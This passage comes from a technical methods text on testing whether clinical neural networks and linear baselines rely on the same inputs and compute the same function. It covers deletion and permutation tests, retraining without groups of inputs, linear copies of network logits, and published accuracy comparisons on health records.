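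Deleting the diagnosis from the trained network's input shows whether the network uses it, while retraining without it shows whether the diagnosis holds information found nowhere else in the record. Training each model only on the inputs with the highest attributions in the other model shows whether those inputs are enough for it to predict well.

### Blanking or permuting a group in a trained model

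The simplest test leaves both models as they are.

1. Choose a group of inputs, such as all events more than a year before the prediction date.
2. Delete those events from the test patients' raw records and rebuild each model's features, so that both models lose the same events.
3. Run both models on the shortened records, and measure the change in each patient's logit and in overall accuracy.

When attributions are measured against an empty record, deleting a group that has its own features in the linear baseline changes the baseline's logit by exactly the group's signed attribution total. A network's output can change by more or less than the total. In the toy network with the logit $-3 + 2HK$, each code has an attribution of 1 for a patient with both codes, but deleting either one lowers the logit by 2. In a network that instead adds 2 to the logit if at least one code is present, each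 code again gets 1, but deleting only one changes nothing. It therefore helps to delete groups together as well as separately.

*Improving palliative care with deep learning* explained a network's predictions by blanking, which meant deleting every occurrence of a code from a patient's record and measuring the fall in the log of the predicted probability. For one patient with a predicted probability of 94.6%, the most influential diagnosis was a history of bladder cancer, but deleting it lowered the log-probability by only 0.0051. The log scale compresses changes near 100%, but the change is still small on the logit scale, at about 0.09, perhaps because other codes in the record contained much the same information.

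Permuting a group, by giving each patient another patient's entries, measures its contribution to accuracy. For a linear model fitted by least squares, *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that permuting feature $j$ raises the mean squared error on the training data by an average of

$$2\,w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

Permuting a feature changes a linear model's predictions by an amount that depends only on the feature's weight and how much the feature varies, not on whether other features carry the same information. Permutation therefore measures what this model uses.

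### Unrealistic records

Both procedures can create records that no real patient would have. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention permuted datasets that contain retired children. In health data, permuting diagnoses could produce a record of a patient who has regular dialysis but no kidney disease.

Removing inputs can produce records unlike any in the training data, which is a particular problem when comparing a network with a linear model. The linear model applies the same weights to these records, but the network's output may be almost arbitrary. If the network's accuracy falls further than the linear model's, the network may rely more on the removed inputs, or it may just perform badly on unfamiliar records.

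*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. An image classifier with 76.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliar images, not from lost information.

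Their solution is to remove inputs and retrain. They rank the inputs by attribution, replace the highest-ranked ones with an average value in both the training and test data, and train a new network from scratch. They repeat this for different proportions of the inputs, training five networks for each.

Removing the same group of inputs from every patient's record is a better way to compare two models. If the analyst uses a model's attributions to choose different entries to remove from each record, the pattern of missing entries may itself reveal the outcome.

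### Retraining without the group

Statisticians call the loss from leaving out an input and retraining LOCO, for "leave out covariates". Verdinelli and Wasserman define it for a group $S$ as

$$\psi(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-S}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big]$$

Here $\mu(X)$ is the best possible prediction of the outcome $Y$ from all the inputs, and $\mu_{-S}(X)$ is the best possible prediction without the group. LOCO is therefore the increase in squared error when the group is removed.

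In practice, trained models replace these ideal predictions, so the network and the linear baseline each have their own value. The analyst deletes the group of inputs from the training and test records, retrains and retunes both models with several seeds, and compares their accuracy with that of models trained on the full records. Au and colleagues give a version that works with any measure of error.

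For one feature in a linear model, LOCO is

$$\psi(j) = w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,(1 - R_j^2)$$

where $R_j^2$ is the share of the feature's variance that the other features can predict. Suppose two features each have a weight of 1 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Permuting either one raises the squared error by 2, but leaving it out and retraining raises the error by only about 0.1. If they were perfect copies, LOCO would be zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman say that this is technically correct, since the model can do without either copy, but they worry that readers will conclude that the model doesn't depend on it.

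Au and colleagues show the same contrast for groups of features. They simulated three groups of ten features each. Two groups were near copies of each other, and the third was almost independent of them. They then trained a support vector machine that can learn curved effects. The last column of the table shows how much each group reduces the squared error when it is the only input, compared with always predicting the average.

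| Group | Increase in error when permuted | Increase in error when left out and retrained | Reduction in error when used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| Second copy | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| Independent group | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

Permuting either copy raises the error more than permuting the independent group does, but retraining without just one copy doesn't raise it at all. Retraining without both copies would raise the error by roughly 4, because the signal they share contributes 4 to the variance of the outcome.

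Borgonovo and colleagues avoid unrealistic data without retraining the main model. They convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors between cases, and convert the results back. They prove that the new data follow the original distribution if the dependence between features is described by a Gaussian copula. The method suits laboratory values better than yes-or-no codes, which have only two values to convert.

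For a perfect predictor and squared error, restricting the permutation in this way gives exactly twice the LOCO importance. The restriction therefore changes the test from measuring how much the model uses a feature to measuring the information that only that feature holds.

#### An example from health costs

*Machine-learning-based prediction models for high-need high-cost patients* reports the accuracy of an L1-penalized logistic regression and a deep network after leaving out different groups of inputs. The table gives their AUCs.

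| Inputs | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data and healthcare costs | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| Clinical data only | 0.708 | 0.716 |
| Age, sex and healthcare costs | 0.821 | 0.839 |

Leaving out past costs lowers the AUC by 0.116 for the regression and 0.126 for the network. Leaving out all clinical data except age and sex lowers it by only 0.003 for each model, although clinical data alone give an AUC of about 0.71. Most of the clinical data's information about future costs must therefore also be present in past costs.

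The network's AUC is 0.018 higher than the regression's, both with and without the clinical data. This difference probably comes from nonlinear effects or interactions among age, sex and costs, not from medical information that the regression failed to capture. Each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.01, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

How useful a group of inputs is also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, adding radiology text to a model of intensive-care patients made almost no difference to predictions of death within 30 days but slightly improved predictions of death within 48 hours.

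#### What retraining can hide

Before retraining a linear baseline with an L1 penalty, the experimenter must decide whether to keep the inputs that the original baseline ignored. If the original baseline used metformin and gave the diabetes diagnosis no weight, a baseline retrained without metformin can use the diagnosis instead. Hooker and colleagues recommend first removing every input that such a model ignored, which is sensible when testing the original baseline's list of inputs. The diagnosis should stay if the goal is to find out whether metformin adds information to the rest of the record.

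Retraining can also make an input seem irrelevant when the original model relied on it. Hooker and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with 16 features. Four contained the signal, and all 16 contained a shared disturbance. When they removed the 12 features that had no signal without retraining the linear model, its accuracy quickly fell. When they retrained it, its accuracy didn't fall until they began to remove the other four. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly makes the 12 features look informative.

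But those 12 features are suppressors, like the second sensor in the earlier example. The original model could use them to subtract the disturbance, so it did rely on them. A retrained model can cancel the disturbance without them by comparing the four remaining features with one another. Both tests gave correct answers, because testing the original model shows whether it relied on the 12 features, while retraining shows whether a new model needs them.

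For the same reason, retraining is a weak check on attributions when inputs overlap. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) retrained models after removing the inputs that Shapley values or integrated gradients ranked highest. Accuracy fell about as much as when lower-ranked inputs were removed. According to the paper, the attributions may have been poor, or other inputs may have replaced the missing ones. *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods* likewise found that rankings varied considerably between methods of calculating Shapley values, but that retrained models had similar accuracy whichever ranking was used to choose the inputs to remove.

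The method can still separate good rankings from bad ones when the differences are large enough. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (Meng, Trinh and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 43,005 intensive-care stays and found that one attribution method, ArchDetect, performed best for every model tested.

### Exchanging inputs between the models

The exchange test combines attributions with retraining.

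1. Rank the inputs by each model's attributions, using only the training patients.
2. Train the linear baseline on the network's top 200 inputs, for example, and the network on the baseline's top 200.
3. For comparison, train each model on its own top 200 and on 200 inputs chosen at random.

If the network performs worse on the baseline's inputs than on its own, its list contains useful information that the baseline's list lacks. Kodialam and colleagues' network would probably show this, because it lost its advantage when they limited it to the codes their linear model had selected. If the baseline still performs worse than the network when both have the network's inputs, the remaining gap comes from how the models combine the inputs.

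Equal accuracy shows that the two lists are about equally informative, but the models may still rely on different inputs. For example, one list may contain diabetes and the other metformin, a diabetes drug.

Published studies usually run only half of this test. *Interpretable integration of unpaired multi-omics for Alzheimer's diagnosis via cross-modal transformer reconstruction* trained a logistic regression on the 200 inputs with the highest integrated gradients in a transformer. The regression's AUC was 0.975, compared with about 0.945 for the best of four simpler ways of choosing inputs. A regression that only adds up the 200 weighted inputs does very well, so most of their information must be available without interactions, although the paper credits the transformer's ability to capture non-linear relationships. None of the four alternatives was the regression's own ranking, so the study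 cannot show whether the transformer chose better inputs than a linear model would have.

*Association of white matter hyperintensity with systemic inflammation markers and cognitive assessments* trained a network on the predictors that a logistic regression had selected. The AUCs were 0.813 for the network and 0.814 for the regression. The network evidently found no useful nonlinear effects or interactions among those predictors. It might have found some among the inputs that the regression had rejected, which it was not given.

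The result was different in *Identification of risk factors for mortality associated with COVID-19*, which gave a logistic regression and a small network the same variables. The regression had an AUC of 0.802 and the network 0.922. With the same inputs, any real gap must come from the functions the models learned. But the study was small, and the regression's 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 0.97.

### How far back models look for signs of colorectal cancer

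Raviez and colleagues removed inputs to find out how many years of history help predict colorectal cancer. They trained a transformer on 1.4 billion events from 3.6 million primary-care patients in London, then trained it further to predict the cancer. For comparison, they trained XGBoost on the number of times each code occurred.

The researchers tested both models on 1,008 people who developed the cancer and 9,582 who did not, all with at least 30 years of records. They first deleted all records older than 2 years, then repeated the test with cutoffs of 4 years, 6 years, and so on up to 30. They also left out the final year before diagnosis so that the models could not use the medical tests that led to the diagnosis. The table gives the AUCs for some of the 15 periods.

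| Years of history | Transformer | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.555 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.572 |
| 14 | 0.581 | 0.589 |
| 18 | 0.590 | 0.586 |
| 24 | 0.579 | 0.589 |
| 30 | 0.580 | 0.584 |

The transformer's AUC rose by 0.040 between 2 and 18 years (95% interval 0.018 to 0.061) and then levelled off. About 80% of the gain came within the first ten years. The AUCs are low partly because the researchers matched the two groups of patients on age and sex, so the models could not use two of the strongest predictors.

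With two years of history, the transformer was ahead of XGBoost by 0.022 (interval 0.000 to 0.043). With 30 years, it was behind by 0.004 (interval −0.026 to 0.017). Raviez and colleagues conclude that the transformer has an advantage when records are sparse, and that counts are enough when records contain more events.

Cutting the history from 30 years to 2 lowered the AUC by 0.056 for XGBoost and by 0.030 for the transformer. Taken at face value, these results show that XGBoost relied more on older history than the transformer did, though many developers would expect the opposite.

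However, this is a blanking test, because the researchers trained each model once, on full histories, and then tested it on shortened ones. This may especially affect a model that uses counts, because a patient with 30 years of illness then looks like someone who has rarely seen a doctor. Short records were less unusual for the transformer, since half the patients in its initial training had 150 entries or fewer. Its early lead may therefore reflect how well it handles shortened records. Retraining both models for each period would test this. The exact position of the peak is also uncertain, because the results come from a single training run and the transformer's AUC fell by only 0.012 between 18 and 20 years.

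Unlike a linear model, XGBoost can learn thresholds and interactions between codes. Its similar accuracy therefore suggests that the order and timing of events added little beyond the counts, but not that interactions added little. A linear model trained on the same counts would help test whether they did. If its AUC rose and levelled off like those of the other two models, a weighted sum would be enough to use the older history. If it stopped improving earlier, older events might be useful mainly in combination with others.

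*Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times on performance* (Hardin and Reps, 2021) provides a template for testing reliance by removing inputs. Hardin and Reps trained logistic regressions with an L1 penalty in five US databases, using lookback periods ranging from 14 days to all available history.

Other studies suggest that a linear model's results would be hard to predict. In *Predictive Modeling of the Hospital Readmission Risk from Patients' Claims Data*, using full history instead of one year raised the AUC from 0.617 to 0.635 for logistic regression and from 0.571 to 0.627 for a neural network, but only from 0.653 to 0.654 for boosted trees. The network gained the most, but it started so far behind that it still did slightly worse than logistic regression. A large gain from older history therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses it better.

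In *Sleep and temperature data from wearable devices support noninvasive detection of diabetes*, logistic regression and XGBoost gained almost equally from more data. Their AUCs rose from 0.73 and 0.74 with one night of data to 0.88 for both with 14 nights. But in *Real-time prediction of HFNC treatment failure in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure*, using twelve hours of data instead of one raised the AUC by 0.03 for logistic regression and 0.114 for a combination of several models.

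### Whether attributions predict the effects of interventions

Removing inputs and similar interventions can also test the attributions themselves. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* did this with a linear model and a small neural network that predicted whether a sentence from a film review was positive. Their inputs were features of the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, extracted with a sparse autoencoder.

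The researchers then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how this changed its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the attributions and these effects.

| Attribution | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, SHAP or integrated gradients | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear model, raw weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
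| Network, SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Network, integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |

SHAP values weakly predicted the size of the effects but did not predict their direction. When the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. For the network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. The paper rightly concludes that agreement between attribution methods does not prove that they predict the effects of an intervention.

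The researchers measured the effects on GPT-2's output, not on the output of the two models that SHAP was explaining, so the results do not show that SHAP misdescribed those models. Even the linear model's attributions, which are exact for its own logit, had a correlation of only 0.256 with the effects on GPT-2. Evidently, the features that help a separate model predict sentiment are not always the ones that drive GPT-2's choice of words.

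The attributions may have failed to predict direction because the study averaged their signed values over 2,000 sentences, using the average of 100 other sentences as the reference. Both sets of sentences came at random from the same dataset, so positive and negative attributions largely cancel, as they do when the references are real patients. The resulting average is mostly noise, and its sign is close to random. The raw weights keep their signs, which would explain why they did much better.

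To test whether a network and a linear baseline rely on the same inputs, we should remove inputs from each model and measure how that model's own output changes. We also need to choose what to replace the removed inputs with.

#### Replacement values

Researchers often judge attribution methods by a deletion score, which measures how quickly a model's output falls as they replace inputs one by one, starting with those the method ranks highest. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) found that the choice of replacement value changes which method scores best. The study tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier, and their order changed considerably depending on whether pixels were replaced with zeros, averages, noise or blurred versions of the image.

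Even for a linear model, which attribution methods perform best provably depends on how the researcher removes inputs. Integrated gradients are among the best methods if inputs are replaced with zero, while plain gradients are among the best if random noise is added to them. This is because setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's weight times its value, but the effect of adding a given amount of noise depends only on the weight. For example, suppose one input has a weight of 1 and a value of 3, and another has a weight of 2 and a value of 1. Setting them to zero changes the output by 3 and 2, respectively, while adding 0.5 to each changes it by 0.5 and 1, which reverses their ranking.

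Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove information while keeping the input realistic. None of the common replacements they tested did both, and those that removed the most information produced the least realistic images.

In health records, deleting a code sets its input to zero, which is also its value when the reference is an empty record. The linear baseline's attributions are then exact, so a deletion score tests only the network's attributions. For a laboratory value, zero may be impossible in a living patient, so a typical value is a better replacement. Repeating the test with replacement entries from similar patients is also sensible. If the network seems to rely more than the baseline on older history only when the analyst blanks that history rather than replacing it, the network may be reacting to the unnatural gap.

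## Comparing the predictions themselves

Testing whether two models compute the same function requires comparing their outputs. Two models can have matching attributions or rely equally on every input and still assign a patient different risks.

An analyst can't check every possible record, so they compare the models on test patients. Agreement on typical patients is weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones, so it helps to also include the shortened and altered records from the removal tests.

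### Correlated logits and shared errors

The simplest comparison is the correlation between the two models' logits across the test patients. It ignores differences in scale, so an overconfident network can still correlate perfectly with the linear baseline. But it mostly reflects the contrast between healthy and very ill patients, about whom any two sensible models will agree. For example, suppose the baseline's logits have a variance of 1, and the network's logits are identical except that they are 2 higher for a random 1% of patients. The correlation is still 0.98, although the network puts those patients' odds more than seven times higher. SARD's correlation of 0.897 with its linear baseline is therefore compatible with many such differences.

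Another simple measure is error overlap, the share of patients about whom both models are wrong. If each model is wrong about 20% of patients and their errors are independent, the overlap will be 4%. If they are wrong about the same patients, it will be 20%.

Two models can easily share more errors than independence would predict, however, because some outcomes are unpredictable from the record. Any good model will wrongly predict survival for a healthy patient who dies in an accident. Two models can therefore share most of their errors and still compute quite different functions. A better benchmark is the error overlap between two retrained copies of the network. Counting how often the two models predict different labels is also useful, since this count does not depend on the outcomes.

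### Fitting a linear model to the network's logits

The linear baseline and the network may disagree only because training gave them different weights. To find out whether any weighted sum could reproduce the network, the analyst can fit a linear model to the network's logits instead of to the patients' outcomes. If $f(x)$ is the network's logit, $\bar f$ its average and $\hat g(x)$ the prediction of this linear copy, the share of variance that the copy leaves unexplained is

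$$1 - R^2 = \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x) - \hat g(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x) - \bar f\big)^2}$$

The sums run over test patients whom the analyst did not use to fit the copy.

The toy network for heart failure and kidney disease, with the logit $-3 + 2HK$, illustrates the calculation. In the earlier population, where 10% of patients had both diseases and 15% had each one alone, the best linear copy gives each disease a weight of 0.67 and leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. The equal attribution shares did not show this difference. If 20% of patients had both diseases and only 1% had each one alone, the copy would leave just 3% unexplained. The result therefore describes how linear the network is only on the patients tested.

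Some of the unexplained variance may be noise from training. For example, suppose the copy explains 85% of the variance and the logits of retrained networks correlate at 0.90. About 10% of each network's variance is then specific to its training run, so the nonlinear part that all the networks share could be as little as 5%. Averaging the logits of several networks before fitting the copy removes most of this noise.

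If the linear copy of the network predicts the outcomes as well as the network does, the parts of the network's predictions that it failed to reproduce don't measurably improve accuracy. If the copy predicts the outcomes better than the original baseline does, the network has found better weights. The copy should have event counts and fine time windows as inputs, because without them a network that merely adds up repeated events will look as if it had learned interactions.

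### How much of the network's success a linear model explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, proposed a measure that combines accuracy and overlap. Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $F$ the label that the network predicts, and $L$ the label that a linear classifier predicts. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that $F$ provides about $Y$, and $I(F;Y|L)$ is the number it still provides to someone who already knows $L$. The performance correlation is the difference:

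$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y|L)$$

$\mu$ measures how much of the network's success the linear classifier accounts for. If $\mu$ equals $I(F;Y)$, the network's label gives no information about $Y$ beyond what the linear classifier's label already gives.

Suppose half of all patients have the outcome, and two classifiers are each right 80% of the time, both for patients who have it and for those who don't. Before any prediction, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each patient's outcome. Either classifier alone reduces this to 0.722 bits, so $I(F;Y)$ is 0.278 bits. If the classifiers are identical, the second adds no information, and $\mu$ is also 0.278 bits.

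If the two models' errors are independent given the outcome, the models agree on 68% of patients and are right for 94% of those. They disagree on the other 32%, where the two labels together predict the outcome no better than a coin toss. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.539 bits. Knowing $F$ as well as $L$ has removed 0.182 bits, so $\mu$ is about 0.096. The table adds two cases.

| Share of each classifier's errors that the other also makes | Patients on whom they disagree | $\mu$ in bits | $\mu$ as a share of $I(F;Y)$ |
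|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.278 | 1.00 |
| 65% | 14% | 0.223 | 0.80 |
| 20% (independent errors) | 32% | 0.096 | 0.34 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.044 | −0.16 |

As the last row shows, $\mu$ is negative when the two labels are worth more together than the sum of what each is worth alone. In the second row, the classifiers still contradict each other on one patient in seven at a ratio of 0.80, which is further from identity than it sounds.

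Estimating $\mu$ only requires counting how often each of the eight combinations of $F$, $L$ and $Y$ occurs in the test data. But if the outcome is so rare that neither model gives any patient a risk above 50%, both predict "no" for everyone and all the quantities are zero. For health records, it makes more sense to flag, say, the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk in each model, or to divide the logits into several bands.

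### What networks learn first

Nakkiran and colleagues used this measure to follow networks during training by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. For three image tasks and one simulated task, they found when the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy and calculated the share of the network's success that the linear classifier explained at that point. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with a random classifier of equal accuracy, whose errors were independent of the network's.

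| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR photographs, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR photographs, first or last five categories | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Simulated data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

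(The paper's main text assigns the ratios of 0.80 and 0.31 to the third task, but its appendix assigns them to the second. The appendix must be right, because a random classifier with 58% accuracy would explain only about 2% of the success of an equally accurate network.)

After this point, the networks became more accurate than the linear classifier, but $\mu$ stayed roughly level, even when they were trained until they fitted every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that networks first learn a nearly linear classifier and keep it while adding more complex structure. They found a similar progression with a deep image network on the third task. When the deep network first matched the accuracy of smaller networks with two, four and six layers, the smaller networks explained 68% to 72% of its success, compared with 20% to 40% for random classifiers.

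The evidence that early learning is mostly linear is good, but the abstract's phrase "almost all" of the improvement overstates ratios of 0.74 to 0.80. The random classifier is also a weak baseline, because it makes errors on arbitrary images, whereas any real classifier tends to fail on the hard ones. A nonlinear classifier of equal accuracy would have better tested whether the early bias is specifically towards linear functions, since it might have explained nearly as much of the network's success. On the third task, where many linear classifiers perform about equally well, the researchers also fitted the linear classifier to the network's own labels, which favours a high ratio.

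A network with a high ratio can still be nonlinear in some regions. In one of the paper's simulations, a linear classifier matched the network's predictions well in the region that contained the data, but the network's decision boundary was highly nonlinear outside that region.

#### Later evidence

Later work broadly confirms that networks learn simple structure first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) examined the statistics of the data rather than the network's function. It found that networks first use differences between the average inputs of each class, then correlations between pairs of inputs, and then more complex patterns. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), language models likewise match the frequencies of short word sequences before they learn more complex structure. *A theory of learning data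 statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found the same order in networks that generate images. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) showed an even simpler initial stage in which networks learn only how common each outcome is, so a clinical network at that stage would give every patient the average risk.

The claim about retention needs more qualification. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested networks on artificial data that matched only the simple statistics of the training data. The networks did well on these data early in training but lost this ability later. This is compatible with the results of Nakkiran and colleagues, who used ordinary test images, because a network can keep correctly classifying the images that a linear model gets right while its function changes a great deal on other inputs.

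Another complication comes from *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024), which measured the complexity and importance of 10,000 features inside an image network. After one pass through the training data, the network relied no more on simple features than on complex ones. After 90 passes, at the end of training, it clearly relied more on simple ones. The nearly linear stage may have ended before the first pass was complete, or the complexity of internal features may be distinct from the complexity of the output.

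It is also unclear why networks learn simple structure first. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that they favour frequent patterns rather than simplicity itself, and that frequent patterns in real data tend to be simple. If so, a clinical network might learn an interaction between two common diseases before the plain effect of a rare one.

Some networks never progress from simple patterns to more complicated ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues, who joined each handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied entirely on the digits, and replacing the photographs did not change their predictions. In a health record, one highly predictive code could similarly stop a network from learning a more complicated pattern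 that carries the same information.

The amount of training data affects how far a network departs from a linear model. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network adopts a more complex feature only when the improvement in its predictions outweighs the added complexity, which requires enough data. In their experiments on partly synthetic data, networks adopted features in the predicted order. A network trained on a few thousand patients may therefore be close to linear even if the same network trained on millions is not. Analysts can check this by fitting a linear copy to networks trained on increasing numbers of patients.

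### Accuracy on coded health records

A network that captured everything in the linear baseline and also learned useful interactions or timing would be more accurate than the baseline. If the gap in accuracy is small, either the network learned little useful extra structure or it missed something the baseline captures. It may still have learned elaborate patterns that don't improve its predictions.

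The most direct way to compare the models' predictions is to give both models the same inputs. John, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this for dementia, lung cancer and bipolar disorder in *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network on six databases from three continents. The inputs were age, sex, a summary score for other illnesses, and yes-or-no features for diagnoses and drugs in the previous year. They found no significant difference in AUC between the methods on new patients from the same database, but logistic regression and XGBoost did better than the neural networks on patients from other databases.

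Interactions between codes seem to have added little in these data. The evidence is strongest for dementia, where the largest database had 306,923 cases and the methods' accuracy converged as the training set grew. Some of the lung cancer datasets had fewer than 100 cases, too few for a network to learn much. The networks also were not given timing or repeated events, so the study cannot show whether that information would improve the predictions.

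Networks that receive the whole sequence have done somewhat better. When researchers retrained SARD on Dutch general-practice records, it predicted deaths and hospital readmissions better than an L1-penalised regression with three time windows, while the regression was marginally better for dementia. The largest difference was for deaths. SARD's area under the precision–recall curve, a measure more sensitive to false alarms than AUC, was 7.3 percentage points higher than the regression's but only 0.7 points higher than XGBoost's. Since XGBoost also used windowed features, most of SARD's advantage over the regression probably came from nonlinear effects or interactions rather than finer details of timing.

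#### Large pretrained models

Newer networks first learn from millions of records without a specified outcome to predict. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared six such networks, each with about 120 million parameters, on 14 tasks at a New York hospital. They froze each network and trained a logistic regression on its internal representation of the patient. The table gives AUCs for some of the tasks. The windowed regression and XGBoost used the same features, which included counts and laboratory values over periods from one day to the patient's full history.

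| Outcome | Windowed logistic regression | XGBoost | Best pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| Stay longer than a week | 0.799 | 0.829 | 0.870 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.707 | 0.765 | 0.780 |
| Heart attack | 0.687 | 0.828 | 0.845 |
| Stroke | 0.751 | 0.882 | 0.876 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.591 | 0.706 | 0.809 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.418 | 0.729 | 0.782 |

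The gaps between the regression and the best network are much larger than in the other studies. XGBoost closes about four-fifths of the gap for readmission, so the network's advantage on that task need not come from the order of events. It closes only about two-fifths of the gap for long stays.

But the regression was clearly poor, since it did worse than random guessing for pancreatic cancer (AUC 0.418) and lupus (0.452). Its features included sums and squared sums of laboratory values, and a few extreme values may have distorted the weights. A better linear baseline would probably have narrowed the gaps considerably. For chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, which affected less than 1% of the patients, a simpler regression on counts had an AUC of 0.720, higher than that of any tree-based model or network.

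Pretraining also makes the gap harder to interpret. The networks had learned from nearly four million patients' records before training on any labels, and the baselines had not. The best network's average lead over the best baseline was 0.06 with few labelled patients and 0.03 with many. Part of its advantage therefore seems to come from having more data, which could improve estimates even of purely additive effects.

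Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger study in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. They trained their largest model, Comet, which has a billion parameters, on the records of 118 million patients. It predicts by simulating a patient's future events many times and counting how often the outcome occurs. Across 78 tasks, it generally matched or beat the best of the regression, XGBoost and transformer models trained for each task. It did worse at predicting complications in patients with high cholesterol, and the researchers, most of whom work for the records company Epic, do not know why. They plot only the best competitor for each task, so the gap between Comet and a regression could be larger than the one they show.

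A larger, pretrained model does not always predict better. Gao and colleagues compared a pretrained transformer with models that used only 776 counts, one for each of 388 categories in each of two periods. In the comparison that used each patient's first prediction date, the count-based models had the highest AUC on five of eight tasks, a system based on language models had the highest on the other three, and the transformer had the highest on none. This is evidence that the sequence of events added little to the predictions. It is not evidence that interactions between inputs added little, because the count-based models were not linear and could also use interactions.

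That transformer could read only 512 entries, which may have limited its performance. In *Context Clues*, Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2025) trained a different type of network to read up to 16,000 entries. Its AUC averaged 0.807 over 14 tasks, against 0.777 for the older transformer. A linear baseline that counts events over the whole history already uses the older entries, so some of this improvement may come from information the baseline already had. Adding explicit markers for the time between events made the networks slightly worse.

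### Examining the disagreements

Average accuracy can hide groups of patients for whom one model is much better. A direct way to look for them is to recalibrate both models, select the test patients whose two logits differ by more than 1, and compare their outcomes with each model's predictions. For example, the network might give 2,000 of these patients an average risk of 20%, while the linear baseline gives them 8%. If 19% of them have the outcome, the network has found a real pattern that the baseline missed, but if 9% do, it has probably fitted noise. The analyst should also check the patients to whom the baseline gives the higher risk, because the network may have missed a pattern there.

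Selecting the patients with the largest differences also selects the largest random errors, so it is better to average the logits of several retrained networks first. A small decision tree that predicts $f - g$, the difference between the two logits, might then show what most of these patients have in common, such as many admissions or a particular pair of diseases. Reading a random sample of their records is also useful, and less misleading than picking one striking case.

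To measure what each model adds overall, the analyst can fit a regression with only the two logits as inputs, using patients on whom neither model was trained:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,f(x) + c\,g(x)$$

If the network has captured everything useful in the baseline, $c$ will be close to zero. If both weights are clearly positive and the combination is more accurate than either model alone, each model captures useful information that the other misses. This can happen even when the two AUCs are equal, so the test can detect differences that cancel out in the AUC.

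### Adding product terms

Once the disagreements suggest an interaction, adding it to the linear baseline is a simple test. For codes $j$ and $k$, the new feature is the product $x_j x_k$, which equals 1 only if the patient has both:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + \sum_j w_j x_j + \sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\,x_j x_k$$

The separate features must stay in the model. Otherwise the product can pick up their individual effects and look like an interaction when there is none.

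Trying every pair is rarely possible. The 37,004 codes in Kodialam and colleagues' data form about 685 million pairs, and most of these occur together in few patients or none. If two codes are independent and each occurs in 1% of patients, only about 10 in 100,000 will have both. The network can help to choose candidates. For a patient with both codes, the analyst deletes each code separately and then both together, and calculates

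$$\Delta_{jk} = f(x) - f(x_{-j}) - f(x_{-k}) + f(x_{-jk})$$

where $x_{-j}$ is the record without code $j$. In a weighted sum of the codes, this is zero. In the toy network, it is 2 for heart failure and kidney disease. Pairs with large values in many patients are good candidates.

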